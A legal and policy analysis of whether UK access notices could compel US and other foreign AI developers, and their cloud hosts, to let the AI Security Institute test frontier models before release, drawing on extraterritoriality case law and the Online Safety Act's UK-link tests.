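# How far UK access notices could reach foreign AI developers and their cloud hosts

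## What an access notice is, and why the developer's location matters

Firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the world's most advanced AI models and are outside "the UK's jurisdictional reach", according to *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. The committee also complained in the report that British officials have no legal power to get access to such models. These statements are in tension, because a new legal power would change little unless UK law could reach the firms in some sense. It therefore matters in what sense the firms are within reach.

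An access notice would be a written legal demand that a developer let a public body examine or test an AI model. The UK has no general power to issue one for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. But many UK statutes let a regulator send a company an information notice, which is a written demand for information or documents, and some of these statutes cover foreign companies. They are the best guide to how well an access notice might work against a developer abroad.

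### Access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which would do the testing, already exists. The government founded it in 2023 to find out what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament of 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. In an earlier statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported their finding that the length of the hacking and other cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. AISI does some of this testing before a model's release, which lets the developer fix faults before they reach the public. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits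 these early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could give it that power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

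That consent was interrupted in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave a more practical motive, which was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the British government early access without falling foul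 of the administration. The Straits Times also carried the story, as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the length of the interruption at 17 days.

That is a short time, but a pre-release test loses most of its point if the release comes first. In his October statement, Narayan said that the government had been working with the labs and the US government to "retain access", and that AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. No UK statute gave British ministers another option, so they had to negotiate with the US government over tests that the developers had previously agreed to themselves.

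### What a notice would add

Developers can currently refuse AISI access without breaking the law, but ignoring a valid access notice would be illegal and carry whatever penalty Parliament had set. A notice might also help a company that is willing to cooperate but under pressure at home not to, because it could tell its own government that British law required it to give access. It is unclear how much this would have helped in September.

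Much would depend on what the notice meant by "access". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone use the same three labels. With black-box access, the tester types in prompts and reads the model's responses. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and are needed to run it. Grey-box access lies between the two.

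An American developer can fairly easily grant black-box access by opening an account for a tester in London, and the weights never leave the United States. For white-box access, it must either send a copy of the weights, its most valuable asset, to Britain or let British officials work on its machines in the United States. Requiring white-box access could therefore provoke a diplomatic dispute.

An access notice would also usually require a company to do more than an information notice does. A company can answer an information notice by writing down what it knows or handing over its files. To let AISI test a model properly, the company may have to switch off safety filters, pay for computing time and make an engineer available to explain odd results. So the law on information notices is a good guide to who can receive a demand from a UK authority, but a weaker guide to what the authority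 can make them do.

Access alone would not let officials stop the deployment of a dangerous model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and, as a separate item, the lack of a power to stop deployment.

### No bill yet

Keir Starmer's government was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* records, but the plans for compulsory testing lapsed while he was prime minister. On 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that AISI was already getting early access to recent frontier models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, which reports the exchange, adds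 that Britain had announced no mandatory testing.

By the autumn the minister sounded less keen. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that copyright law in any case makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated English law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is not banned from training. Even if the minister is right on every point, he has shown only that nobody will build a frontier model in Britain. Nearly all the models that British people and businesses use are built elsewhere, so if anything his argument implies that foreign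 developers are the only ones worth legislating about.

The October statement again relied on access by agreement. It said ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, but those Narayan mentioned concerned matters such as the reporting of near misses and AI incidents. Twelve days after the committee's report, the present prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he sets out four principles for AI. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the labs. This goes further than anything AISI had a right to in early December 2026, when a developer could still refuse access. Yet in the government's own account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We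 need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation.

### Three questions about reach

If Parliament passed an access power, three separate questions would determine whether a foreign developer was within its "jurisdictional reach".

1. Does UK law apply to the company?
2. Can the authority validly deliver the notice to it?
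3. Can anyone enforce the notice if the company refuses?

Parliament settles the first through the wording of the Act. Under UK constitutional law, it may legislate for anyone anywhere. In the standard example, from the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, smoking in the streets of Paris is an offence if Parliament makes it one. An English court would have to apply that law, but the Paris police would not enforce it. The smoker would therefore be subject to the law but safe from punishment as long as he stayed out of England.

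Conversely, a developer can be within reach of the English courts when its conduct is not. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English courts, claiming among other things that Stability had copied its pictures to train the model. Stability is a London company, so Getty could easily find it and bring it to court. But as Breese recounts, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of any training in the UK, and abandoned that part of the case.

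Delivering a notice, which lawyers call service, is often a formality. It becomes an obstacle when a statute says how an authority must give the notice and the company has no address, officer or agent in the places the statute allows. Enforcement depends mostly on what the company has to lose in Britain: money in a UK bank, staff, customers or permission to trade. If it has none of these, the UK authority needs help from a court in the company's own country, and that court may well decline.

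The committee has a fair point about enforcement, at least for a developer with no people or property in the UK. But its claim is too strong as a statement about whether UK law can apply. The Online Safety Act 2023 already covers some online services whose providers are abroad. The committee mentions only the location of a firm's headquarters, which doesn't settle any of the three questions by itself. An American developer with a London office and millions of British users is in a very different position from a Chinese developer that publishes its weights online for anyone to download and has never had a presence in the UK.

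### Parent and subsidiary

The London office complicates matters because it usually belongs to a different company. A large business is normally a group, in which a parent company owns the shares of other companies, called subsidiaries, and can appoint their directors. Under the principle of separate legal personality, each company is a separate person in law, with its own property, debts and duties, even though people speak of the whole group as one firm with one name.

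English courts rarely disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a bootmaker had turned his business into a company and kept nearly all the shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords refused to make him pay its debts. *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) is closer to the present problem, with the countries reversed. Americans injured by asbestos had won a judgment in Texas against Cape, an English company that had sold asbestos in the United States with the help of an American subsidiary. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment in England. It held that the subsidiary's presence in America did not count as Cape's own, even though Cape owned the subsidiary and had set up the group partly to shield itself from such liabilities. The Supreme Court drew the exceptions narrowly in *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013). Roughly,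 a court will disregard the separation when someone has used a company to evade a duty he already had.

An access notice addressed to a UK subsidiary therefore binds only that subsidiary. If the parent owns the model, the subsidiary may truthfully reply that it has nothing to give access to. It also cannot order the parent to help, because the parent controls the subsidiary. A court will not treat the group as one legal person merely because its website presents it that way. Parliament can pass an Act that covers other members of a group, and in some fields it has, but the wording of the Act has to provide for this.

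### The example company

The example company used here is invented, because real developers differ in their arrangements and do not publish all of them. It is a US developer with a parent company incorporated in Delaware, where many American businesses register, and one subsidiary in London.

| Asset or activity | Who owns or runs it | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of the models | Delaware parent | A cloud company's data centres in the US |
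| Research and sales staff | London subsidiary | London |
| Released models, through the developer's own website | Delaware parent | Open to UK customers |
| Released models, through a cloud marketplace | A separate cloud company | Marketplace with UK data centres |
| A new model, not yet released | Delaware parent | US cloud |
| A model for internal use only | Delaware parent | US cloud |

AISI would most like to see the new model, but it may be hard to reach with an access notice. The London subsidiary is easy to find and has staff and money in Britain, but it doesn't own the weights. The American parent owns them and could open an account for AISI in an afternoon, but whether a UK statute covers the parent will depend on what connection with Britain the statute requires. The parent's released models have many British customers, but the new model will have none until it is released, when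 it is too late for a pre-release test. The developer may use the internal model for years, perhaps to help build its successors, without ever offering it to customers in the UK.

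## How courts read a notice power that does not mention foreign companies

Parliament often lets a regulator demand information from "any person" without saying where that person must be. English judges start from the presumption against extraterritorial effect, which is that an Act does not govern what foreigners do abroad unless Parliament said so or clearly implied it. If Parliament created an access power over "any person" without mentioning location, the example company's Delaware parent would have to comply only if a court found something else in the Act to overcome that presumption.

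### Why judges start from this assumption

Lord Rodger gave the usual reasons in *Al-Skeini* (2007), a case about British troops in Iraq. The Court of Appeal quoted him in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024). In his view, an attempt by Parliament to govern another state's subjects while they were outside the UK would usually be "objectionable in terms of international comity and futile in practice". Comity, the respect that states show for each other's authority, is less than a rule of international law, but judges hesitate to conclude that Parliament meant to ignore it. Jennings made the same point about futility with his smoker in Paris, but Lord Rodger also infers from it that Parliament probably didn't intend to pass such a law, since it would gain little by doing so.

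The presumption applies weakly, if at all, to British citizens, because international law allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad. Courts also apply it section by section, so an Act may cover foreigners in some sections but not others. A clause stating that an Act "extends to England and Wales" doesn't help either side, because it identifies the legal system the Act belongs to and not whose conduct the Act governs.

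Parliament can displace the presumption in a few words. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes torture an offence in the UK "or elsewhere". The Bribery Act 2010 covers some acts abroad by people with a "close connection" to the UK, and defines who has one. The Online Safety Act also expressly addresses services outside the UK.

If an Act does not expressly apply a notice power to foreign companies, a court can still find that Parliament implied it, though the Court of Appeal calls the threshold relatively high. Judges look at the Act's purpose and history, and ask whether it could achieve that purpose without applying abroad. They also consider whether the power could be enforced there, what other states might think, and whether the penalty is criminal or civil. Judges have to weigh these factors against each other, and the authorities won two of four leading cases on fairly similar powers.

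### Two demands that failed

In 2007 an Israeli court convicted a Mr Perry of frauds connected with a pension scheme he had run there. The following year the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), then the UK body that pursued criminals' assets, found about £14 million in London bank accounts in the names of Mr Perry and his family, according to Macfarlanes' *Limited powers of recovery* (2012). To find out what else they owned, SOCA obtained a disclosure order under section 357 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which allowed it to send people notices demanding information, with criminal penalties for not complying. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2012) reports that none of the family lived in the UK, so SOCA sent the notices to Mr Perry's house in London.

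The Supreme Court held in *Perry v Serious Organised Crime Agency* (2012) that SOCA could use disclosure orders only against people within the UK. *Case Comment* (Margetts, 2013) concludes that such an order could not authorise notices to people abroad. The Perrys' house and large bank balance in London did not bring them within the power. The criminal penalty for not complying counted heavily against SOCA, because international law rarely allows one state to make it a crime for another state's citizens to withhold information in their own country. The presumption that UK statutes apply only within the UK was not the only consideration, however. On the related question of whether SOCA could recover property abroad, Lord Phillips ruled for the Perrys but said they had placed "undue weight" on the presumption, according to the summary in *Perry and Others v Serious Organised Crime Agency*.

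*R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021) is closer to the example company's position. KBR, Inc is an American parent company with British subsidiaries and no fixed place of business in the UK. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, was investigating one of the subsidiaries. Section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 lets the SFO's director require the person under investigation "or any other person" to produce documents, and failure to comply is an offence.

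According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the SFO sent the subsidiary a notice in April 2017. The subsidiary handed over some documents but said that its parent held some of the material, if it existed, in the United States. In July, officers of the parent company met the SFO in London, where officials handed the company's executive vice president a second notice demanding documents that the parent held abroad.

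The High Court upheld the second notice in 2018. It read a limit into section 2(3) so that the SFO's power would not extend worldwide. The SFO could demand documents from a foreign company only if the company had a "sufficient connection" with the UK, and the court found that KBR, Inc did.

All five Supreme Court justices disagreed. Section 2(3) had no express words about foreign companies, and the rest of the Act did not settle the question. The SFO argued that serious fraud is often international, so the power would be ineffective unless it applied abroad. Lord Lloyd-Jones, who gave the judgment, concluded from the Act's history that Parliament had meant the SFO to get foreign evidence through reciprocal arrangements with other countries. Later Acts had built these into a system of mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence for it, with rules about how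 the requesting state may use the documents and when it must return them. He thought it unlikely that Parliament had set up this system while also letting the SFO bypass it by sending a letter backed by the threat of prosecution. He also found section 2(3) very similar to the power in *Perry*.

He rejected the High Court's "sufficient connection" test because Parliament had not enacted one, and a court that added it would be rewriting the statute. The presumption requires a court to decide whether Parliament intended the power to cover foreign companies at all. If it did not, a company's links with the UK cannot supply that intention, however strong they are. When Parliament wants a connection test, it can write one and specify which connections count, as it did in the Bribery Act.

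The vice president's presence in London when he took the notice did not help the SFO either. An authority that lacks power over a foreign company does not gain it by giving a notice to one of the company's officers during a visit to the UK. The SFO kept the power to make a UK company produce documents that the company itself holds overseas. To obtain documents from foreign companies, it must use the same procedures as everyone else, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on the ruling.

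### Two demands that succeeded

Tony Jimenez, a British citizen and former UK taxpayer, was living in Dubai when the tax authority, HMRC, began to question whether he had been non-resident in earlier years. According to RPC's *Jimenez* (2019), HMRC sent a notice to his Dubai address in May 2016 under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008, asking for bank details and a record of his visits to the UK between 2004 and 2013. A tax tribunal had approved the notice in advance.

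The High Court quashed the notice. Ross Martin's *Non-residents may take no notice of Schedule 36* lists the judge's reasons. One was that the same Schedule provides for inspections of business premises, which HMRC could hardly carry out overseas. The judge also pointed out that HMRC can use its powers on behalf of foreign tax authorities. According to Tax Adviser's *A request too far*, he inferred that HMRC should ask those authorities for the same help when the taxpayer is abroad. A similar argument later succeeded in *KBR*.

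In January 2019 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It held that international law did not prevent HMRC from serving a notice abroad about a person's UK tax affairs, as Simmons & Simmons' *Service of HMRC information notices on non-residents* (2019) reports. Regulation Tomorrow's *HMRC information notice held to have extraterritorial effect* (2019) described the ruling as part of a trend towards reading investigators' powers in the light of their purpose. The Supreme Court limited that trend two years later in *KBR*, but it distinguished *Jimenez* without saying it was wrong. It did so because HMRC could use the power only to check the tax position of someone who was, or might be, liable to UK tax, and because ignoring the notice was not a crime.

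In the BMW and Volkswagen litigation, the courts considered whether the same reasoning could cover a foreign company. In March 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether carmakers had colluded over the recycling of old vehicles in the UK. Section 26 of the Competition Act 1998 lets the CMA require "any person" to produce documents or information relevant to an investigation. The Act defines "person" to include an "undertaking", competition law's term for a business that acts as a single economic unit, even if it contains several companies.

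The CMA sent notices covering the British subsidiaries, the German parents and every other company in each group. BMW's subsidiary answered for itself but said it could not get its parent's documents. The parent, BMW AG, refused to respond further and added that even voluntary compliance might breach German and EU data protection law. In December 2022 the CMA fined it £30,000 plus £15,000 for each further day of refusal, the most the law allowed. BMW AG appealed against the fine, and Volkswagen AG asked the High Court to review its notice.

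In a joint judgment of February 2023, the Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court ruled for the carmakers. The judges called the CMA's main argument "obviously wrong" and its reading of section 26 "aggressively extraterritorial", because a notice to one British company could oblige affiliates worldwide to respond even if the CMA had never contacted them. They accepted that the ban on cartels applied to some conduct abroad, but gave this almost no weight. They reasoned that an investigation comes before any finding that a company has broken the ban, and that even a purely domestic cartel may leave evidence overseas.

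The Court of Appeal reversed them in January 2024, and the main disagreement was over this point. The Act prohibits cartels that businesses implement, or intend to implement, in the UK. A cartel between American, Canadian and Japanese companies with no British presence can therefore break UK law, and both sides agreed that the CMA may investigate it. Section 26 begins with the words "for the purposes of an investigation", so the appeal judges concluded that the power to gather evidence covered the same companies as the ban and the investigation, unless Parliament had indicated otherwise, and that it had not. Courts usually look for words that extend a power abroad, but these judges in effect looked for words that confined section 26 to the UK.

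The judges also thought the carmakers' reading would encourage conspirators to meet offshore and keep their papers there, making them more or less immune from investigation. On comity, they noted that the CMA doesn't have to send a notice, so it can choose not to when another state might object. The CMA's barrister accepted that a surprise inspection of foreign premises was "out of the question" and that penalties might be hard to enforce abroad. The judges agreed that these were practical problems for the CMA and did not show what Parliament had intended. That is hard to reconcile with Lord Rodger, who treated futility as evidence of intention.

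The carmakers could not point to a system like the one in *KBR* either. The CMA had signed a memorandum with its American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts in 2020, but this was administrative, and the parties had never concluded the agreement on investigative help that it envisaged. The European Commission was investigating the same industry at the same time, but Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *UK CAT Puts the Brakes on the CMA's Extra-Territorial Investigation Efforts* (2023) notes that the two authorities had no agreement allowing them to share what they found.

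The CMA also won on a second ground, that a British subsidiary can be required to produce documents held anywhere in its group. This ground depends on the special meaning of "undertaking", which would not automatically apply to an access power.

### The abandoned appeal and the 2024 amendment

The Supreme Court gave both carmakers permission to appeal in April 2024 but never heard the case. The CMA's case page, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*, shows that the cartel investigation ended in a settlement in April 2025, with fines of more than £77 million across the industry. Two months later Volkswagen AG withdrew its appeal. BMW AG also withdrew, and the CMA reduced BMW AG's penalty for ignoring the notice to zero.

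The Court of Appeal's ruling therefore stands, and lower courts must follow it where it applies. But the Supreme Court has not said whether the ruling is consistent with *KBR*, and could hold that it is not.

The question matters much less for the CMA now because Parliament has rewritten the power. Ashurst attributes the change to uncertainty caused by the litigation. Section 44B, which the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* added to the Competition Act, has been in force since 1 January 2025. It states that the CMA may give a section 26 notice to a person outside the UK, and demand documents held there, if it is investigating that person's own activities or the person has a "UK connection". British nationals, habitual residents, UK companies and anyone who carries on business in the UK have such a connection.

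Section 44B also preserves any other power the CMA has to send notices abroad, so the Court of Appeal's broader reading may still matter for a foreign witness who meets neither condition.

Parliament made similar changes elsewhere in the 2024 Act, and the one on market studies is the most relevant to AI. In a market study, the CMA examines how a whole market works and need not suspect anyone of an offence. It may send notices abroad for these studies only to people with one of the listed links to the UK. AISI's position would be similar, since it tests models to find out what they can do and need not suspect the developer of anything.

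### What separates the cases

| Case | Who received the demand | Penalty for refusing | Was the authority checking the recipient's own compliance with UK law? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Perry* | Family abroad with money in London | Criminal | No | Failed |
| *KBR* | US parent of a company under investigation | Criminal | No | Failed |
| *Jimenez* | British citizen in Dubai | Civil | Yes, his tax | Upheld |
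| BMW and Volkswagen | German parents of UK subsidiaries | Civil | Yes, a suspected cartel | Upheld |

The authorities lost both cases with criminal penalties and won both with civil ones. They also lost whenever they wanted evidence from someone whose own compliance with UK law was not in question. These two differences occur together in all four cases, so the results alone can't show which mattered more.

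In the carmakers' case, the Competition Act had originally made it a crime to refuse a section 26 notice, and Parliament later substituted a civil penalty. The carmakers argued that Parliament's intention should be read from the original version. The Court of Appeal looked at the Act as it stood when the CMA made its decisions, but added that the old criminal penalty would not have settled the matter. It was persuaded by the fact that UK competition law already applied to the German parents' conduct. A civil penalty therefore removes one strong objection to a notice, but doesn't by itself show that Parliament meant the notice to apply abroad.

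The existence of another route to the evidence was important in *KBR*, and the lack of one helped the CMA. But this factor can't be decisive, because HMRC won on appeal in *Jimenez* even though the High Court judge had identified another route. The purpose of the power is not enough either. Every investigator can argue that wrongdoers keep evidence abroad, and the SFO lost despite making that argument.

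*Jimenez* is also weaker support for a notice to an American company than it first appears, because Jimenez was a British citizen and the presumption applies only weakly to British citizens.

### An access power given to the Delaware parent

Suppose an Act let ministers require "any person" who develops a frontier model to give AISI access to it, and set no rule about where the developer had to be. Ministers send a notice to the example company's parent in Delaware, asking to test the new model. The parent refuses and challenges the notice in the High Court.

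The Delaware parent's lawyers would begin with *KBR*. Like KBR, Inc, the parent is an American company, and what the authority wants is in the United States. They would add that Parliament has had a clause for foreign recipients available since 2024 and chose not to use it, which makes an omission now look more deliberate than one in 1987. The government could reply that the Supreme Court relied on KBR, Inc never having carried on business in the UK, whereas the Delaware parent sells its released models to British customers through its website. This difference is real but probably small. It might weaken the initial presumption against extraterritorial effect, but it can't be enough by itself, because the Supreme Court refused to treat a company's connections to the UK as a substitute for Parliament's intention.

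The parent could also argue that an access notice intrudes further on another state's authority than a request for documents, because the developer might have to switch off safeguards on machines in the United States or open its weights to foreign officials. The White House's intervention in September 2026 suggests that the objection would have a practical basis. The government could reply, as the CMA did, that having a power does not oblige it to use it. Ministers could ask only for black-box access and not for the weights.

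The government's best argument would be that the power is almost useless if it does not reach foreign developers. Section 2(3) was still useful to the SFO after *KBR* because there are many British companies to investigate. Few companies in the UK develop frontier models, so a domestic access power would apply to hardly anyone. The parent might reply that there is at least one such company, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Even so, a court would be reluctant to conclude that Parliament had passed an Act about frontier AI that did not reach most frontier developers.

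The government could add that no established system exists for one state to compel a developer to open its model to another state's testers. Developers let AISI test models by agreement, but these agreements are a poor substitute for the mutual legal assistance in *KBR*, which rested on Acts of Parliament and had its own safeguards.

The government would lack the argument that won the carmakers' case. The Court of Appeal gave the CMA's evidence power the same reach as a ban that already applied to foreign companies. If the new Act contained only an access power, there would be no ban or duty from which to infer its reach. AISI would be examining a model only to understand it, and the parent would be in much the same position as KBR, Inc, as a foreign company holding something that British officials would find useful. If refusal were a crime, the parent would very likely win. With a civil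 penalty the result is harder to predict, but the parent would still have the stronger case unless the court gave great weight to how little the power could otherwise do.

The answer would change if the Act also imposed safety duties on anyone who supplies a frontier model to people in the UK, and let ministers use access notices to check compliance. The parent would then be a regulated company whose own conduct was under examination, as BMW AG was. If the penalties were civil, the government would probably win in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, though the Supreme Court might take a narrower view.

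That route leaves a gap where AISI would least want one, because a duty on models supplied in the UK does not obviously apply to a model that nobody in the UK can use yet. The ban on cartels avoids a similar gap by covering agreements that businesses intend to implement in the UK. Parliament could write an AI duty the same way to cover planned releases, but it would still not cover a model that the developer plans to use only internally.

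If Parliament added a clause like section 44B, this argument would be unnecessary, because the Delaware parent could no longer dispute that the power applied to some foreign companies. It could argue only that it was not one of them, for instance by denying that sales through a website in the United States amount to carrying on business in the UK.

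## Tests of connection with the UK, and the problem of an unreleased model

When Parliament applies a power to companies abroad, it normally requires a specified connection with the UK. This UK-link test largely removes the need to argue about the presumption against extraterritorial effect. Existing tests differ most in whether the connection must be that of a service, a person, an asset or a line of business. The choice is critical for an access notice because the model AISI would most like to test may have no connection with the UK yet, even when its developer has several.

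### The Online Safety Act's test

The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates two kinds of service. On a user-to-user service, such as a social network, people can come across content that other users have posted. A search service is or includes a search engine. Under section 4, either kind of service "has links with the United Kingdom" if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It has a significant number of UK users.
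2. UK users are one of its target markets, or the only one.
3. Individuals can use it in the UK, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it presents a material risk of significant harm to people there.

The harm condition is met only if the risk comes from what users post on a user-to-user service or from the search content on a search service.

The company's own location doesn't matter. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, estimates in its *Overview of regulated services* that more than 100,000 services could be within the Act's scope, most of them based overseas. But under section 8, the duties on a user-to-user service extend only to its design, operation and use in the UK, or as it affects UK users.

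The Act does not define a "significant number". Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025), written for providers of pornography, interprets it as a number that is "material in the nature and context of the service", which need not be large. Part of its reasoning is specific to pornography, since children could still see it if small sites were exempt. Ofcom's *Request for information* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, says the regulator has no standard definition and considers each case separately.

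Ofcom took this approach with 4chan, an American message board. 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and said that 7% of its users were British, which implies about 1.4 million people. An outside estimate put monthly UK users at only about 265,000 to 360,000. In its *Provisional Decision* (2025), Ofcom did not need to choose between these figures, because it considered even hundreds of thousands of users significant. It also found that the UK was a target market, since 4chan advertised its British audience to potential advertisers. Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act* reports that the final decision relied on the 7% figure and on Britain being 4chan's second-largest source of users.

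The harm condition can cover a service with very few UK users. Ofcom estimated that the image-sharing site Im.ge had 855 UK users a month, according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?*. Child protection organisations had found sexual abuse material on the site, and Ofcom concluded that it presented a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. The law firm Bristows (2025) thinks this condition is meant to catch services that the other two conditions miss, so it expects a broad reading, though a court might read the condition more narrowly than Ofcom does.

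The example company's website would easily meet the conditions about users and target markets. It sells to British customers, and Ofcom's guidance treats revenue from UK users as a sign that the UK is a target market. A popular chatbot would also easily have enough UK users. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them.

### Whether the Act covers AI chatbots

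A chatbot with millions of British users can still be outside the Act, because a service must both have a UK link and be of a kind that the Act regulates. A private conversation with a chatbot does not make it a user-to-user service, because no other user sees the conversation.

Some chatbots come within the Act because of their other features. One that lets people share its output with other users may be a user-to-user service, and one that searches several websites or databases may be a search service. A chatbot that can generate pornographic images may fall under the separate rules on pornography, which do not cover text-only content. Under Ofcom's guidance, a developer cannot avoid those rules just by banning pornography in its terms of service, because its safeguards must actually prevent it. These features have little to do with how capable a model is, so the Act may cover a weak image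 generator but not a chatbot that gives expert help with hacking.

Parliament partly addressed this gap in 2026 with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The new Act adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that ministers may now extend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. These are the serious crimes that the Online Safety Act singles out. The power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content.

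It does not bring any chatbot within the Act until ministers make regulations. In March, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had proposed chatbot offences of her own, complained that the government was taking a very broad power without matching it with substance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). In April, the government offered to report on its progress by the end of the year, according to Parallel Parliament's record of a later debate.

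Even a broad use of section 216A would do little to help AISI. The power concerns illegal content and crime, so it would not obviously cover a test of whether a model could evade human control. It is also limited to internet services, meaning services made available over the internet, so it does not cover a model that is still inside the developer's laboratory.

### Data protection, investment and digital markets

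Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, the connection with the UK depends on an activity, the processing of personal data. Article 3 applies the law to processing in the context of the activities of a UK establishment, such as an office, even if the computers are abroad. The law also applies to an organisation with no UK establishment if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK, or to monitoring what they do there.

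The monitoring rule can apply to a company with no British customers. Clearview AI is an American company that collects images of faces from the public internet and sells a service for identifying people. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, issued an enforcement notice and fined Clearview £7.5 million (Bloomberg Law, *UK Court Upholds Most of Enforcement Against Clearview AI*, 2025). Clearview replied that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction.

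According to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal*, the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to its customers' monitoring of people in the UK, which met the territorial test. But it held that the processing fell outside the subject matter of the law because the customers were all foreign law enforcement and national security bodies. The Commissioner appealed.

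In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal accepted three of the Commissioner's four grounds. According to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), these included that Clearview's processing related to monitoring UK residents and that work for foreign agencies did not take it outside UK law. The decision confirmed the Commissioner's jurisdiction to issue the notices, as Clifford Chance's *ICO v Clearview AI* (2025) reports, though a higher court could still disagree.

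Parliament could use a similar idea for a model that people abroad might use to harm people in Britain. The analogy is imperfect because Clearview was already processing British residents' pictures when the Commissioner acted, while the harm that an untested model might do to them is only a prediction.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, and if necessary block, purchases of sensitive businesses and assets. Ministers may send an information notice abroad to UK nationals, people who ordinarily live in the UK, bodies formed under UK law, anyone who carries on business in the UK, and certain buyers of UK businesses and assets. Because these tests apply to the recipient, the information can concern something that has never been in the UK, provided that ministers need it for their work under the Act.

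The same Act has a separate test for assets that suits AI fairly well. Assets include source code, algorithms and other commercially valuable information, and a model's weights would probably count. Such an asset qualifies if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK, or with supplying goods or services to people there.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 adds a test of size. It lets the CMA set special rules for a few very powerful technology firms. The firm must carry on a digital activity that has a significant number of UK users, forms part of its business in the UK, or is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. Its group must also have an annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

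Turnover is easy to measure, and a high threshold spares small companies, but turnover is a poor guide to which models AISI should test. A young company can train a very capable model before it has sold much, and a conglomerate can pass the threshold by selling unrelated products such as phones.

### A model that nobody in Britain can use

An unreleased model has no UK users, and so no revenue from them. It does not meet even the Online Safety Act's harm condition, which requires that individuals in the UK be able to use the service.

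How serious this problem is depends on what the law treats as the service. Developers often put a new model into a chatbot that people already use. If the law regulates the chatbot, its UK link exists before the new model arrives, and the new model is a planned change to a regulated service. Section 9 of the Online Safety Act already requires a provider to carry out a further assessment of the risks from illegal content before making any significant change to a service's design or operation.

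An AI statute could copy this by requiring a developer to give AISI access before it adds a new model to a service with UK users. That would probably cover most of the example company's releases, but it would be less reliable if the company launched a model as a separate product or offered it only to Americans for the first few months.

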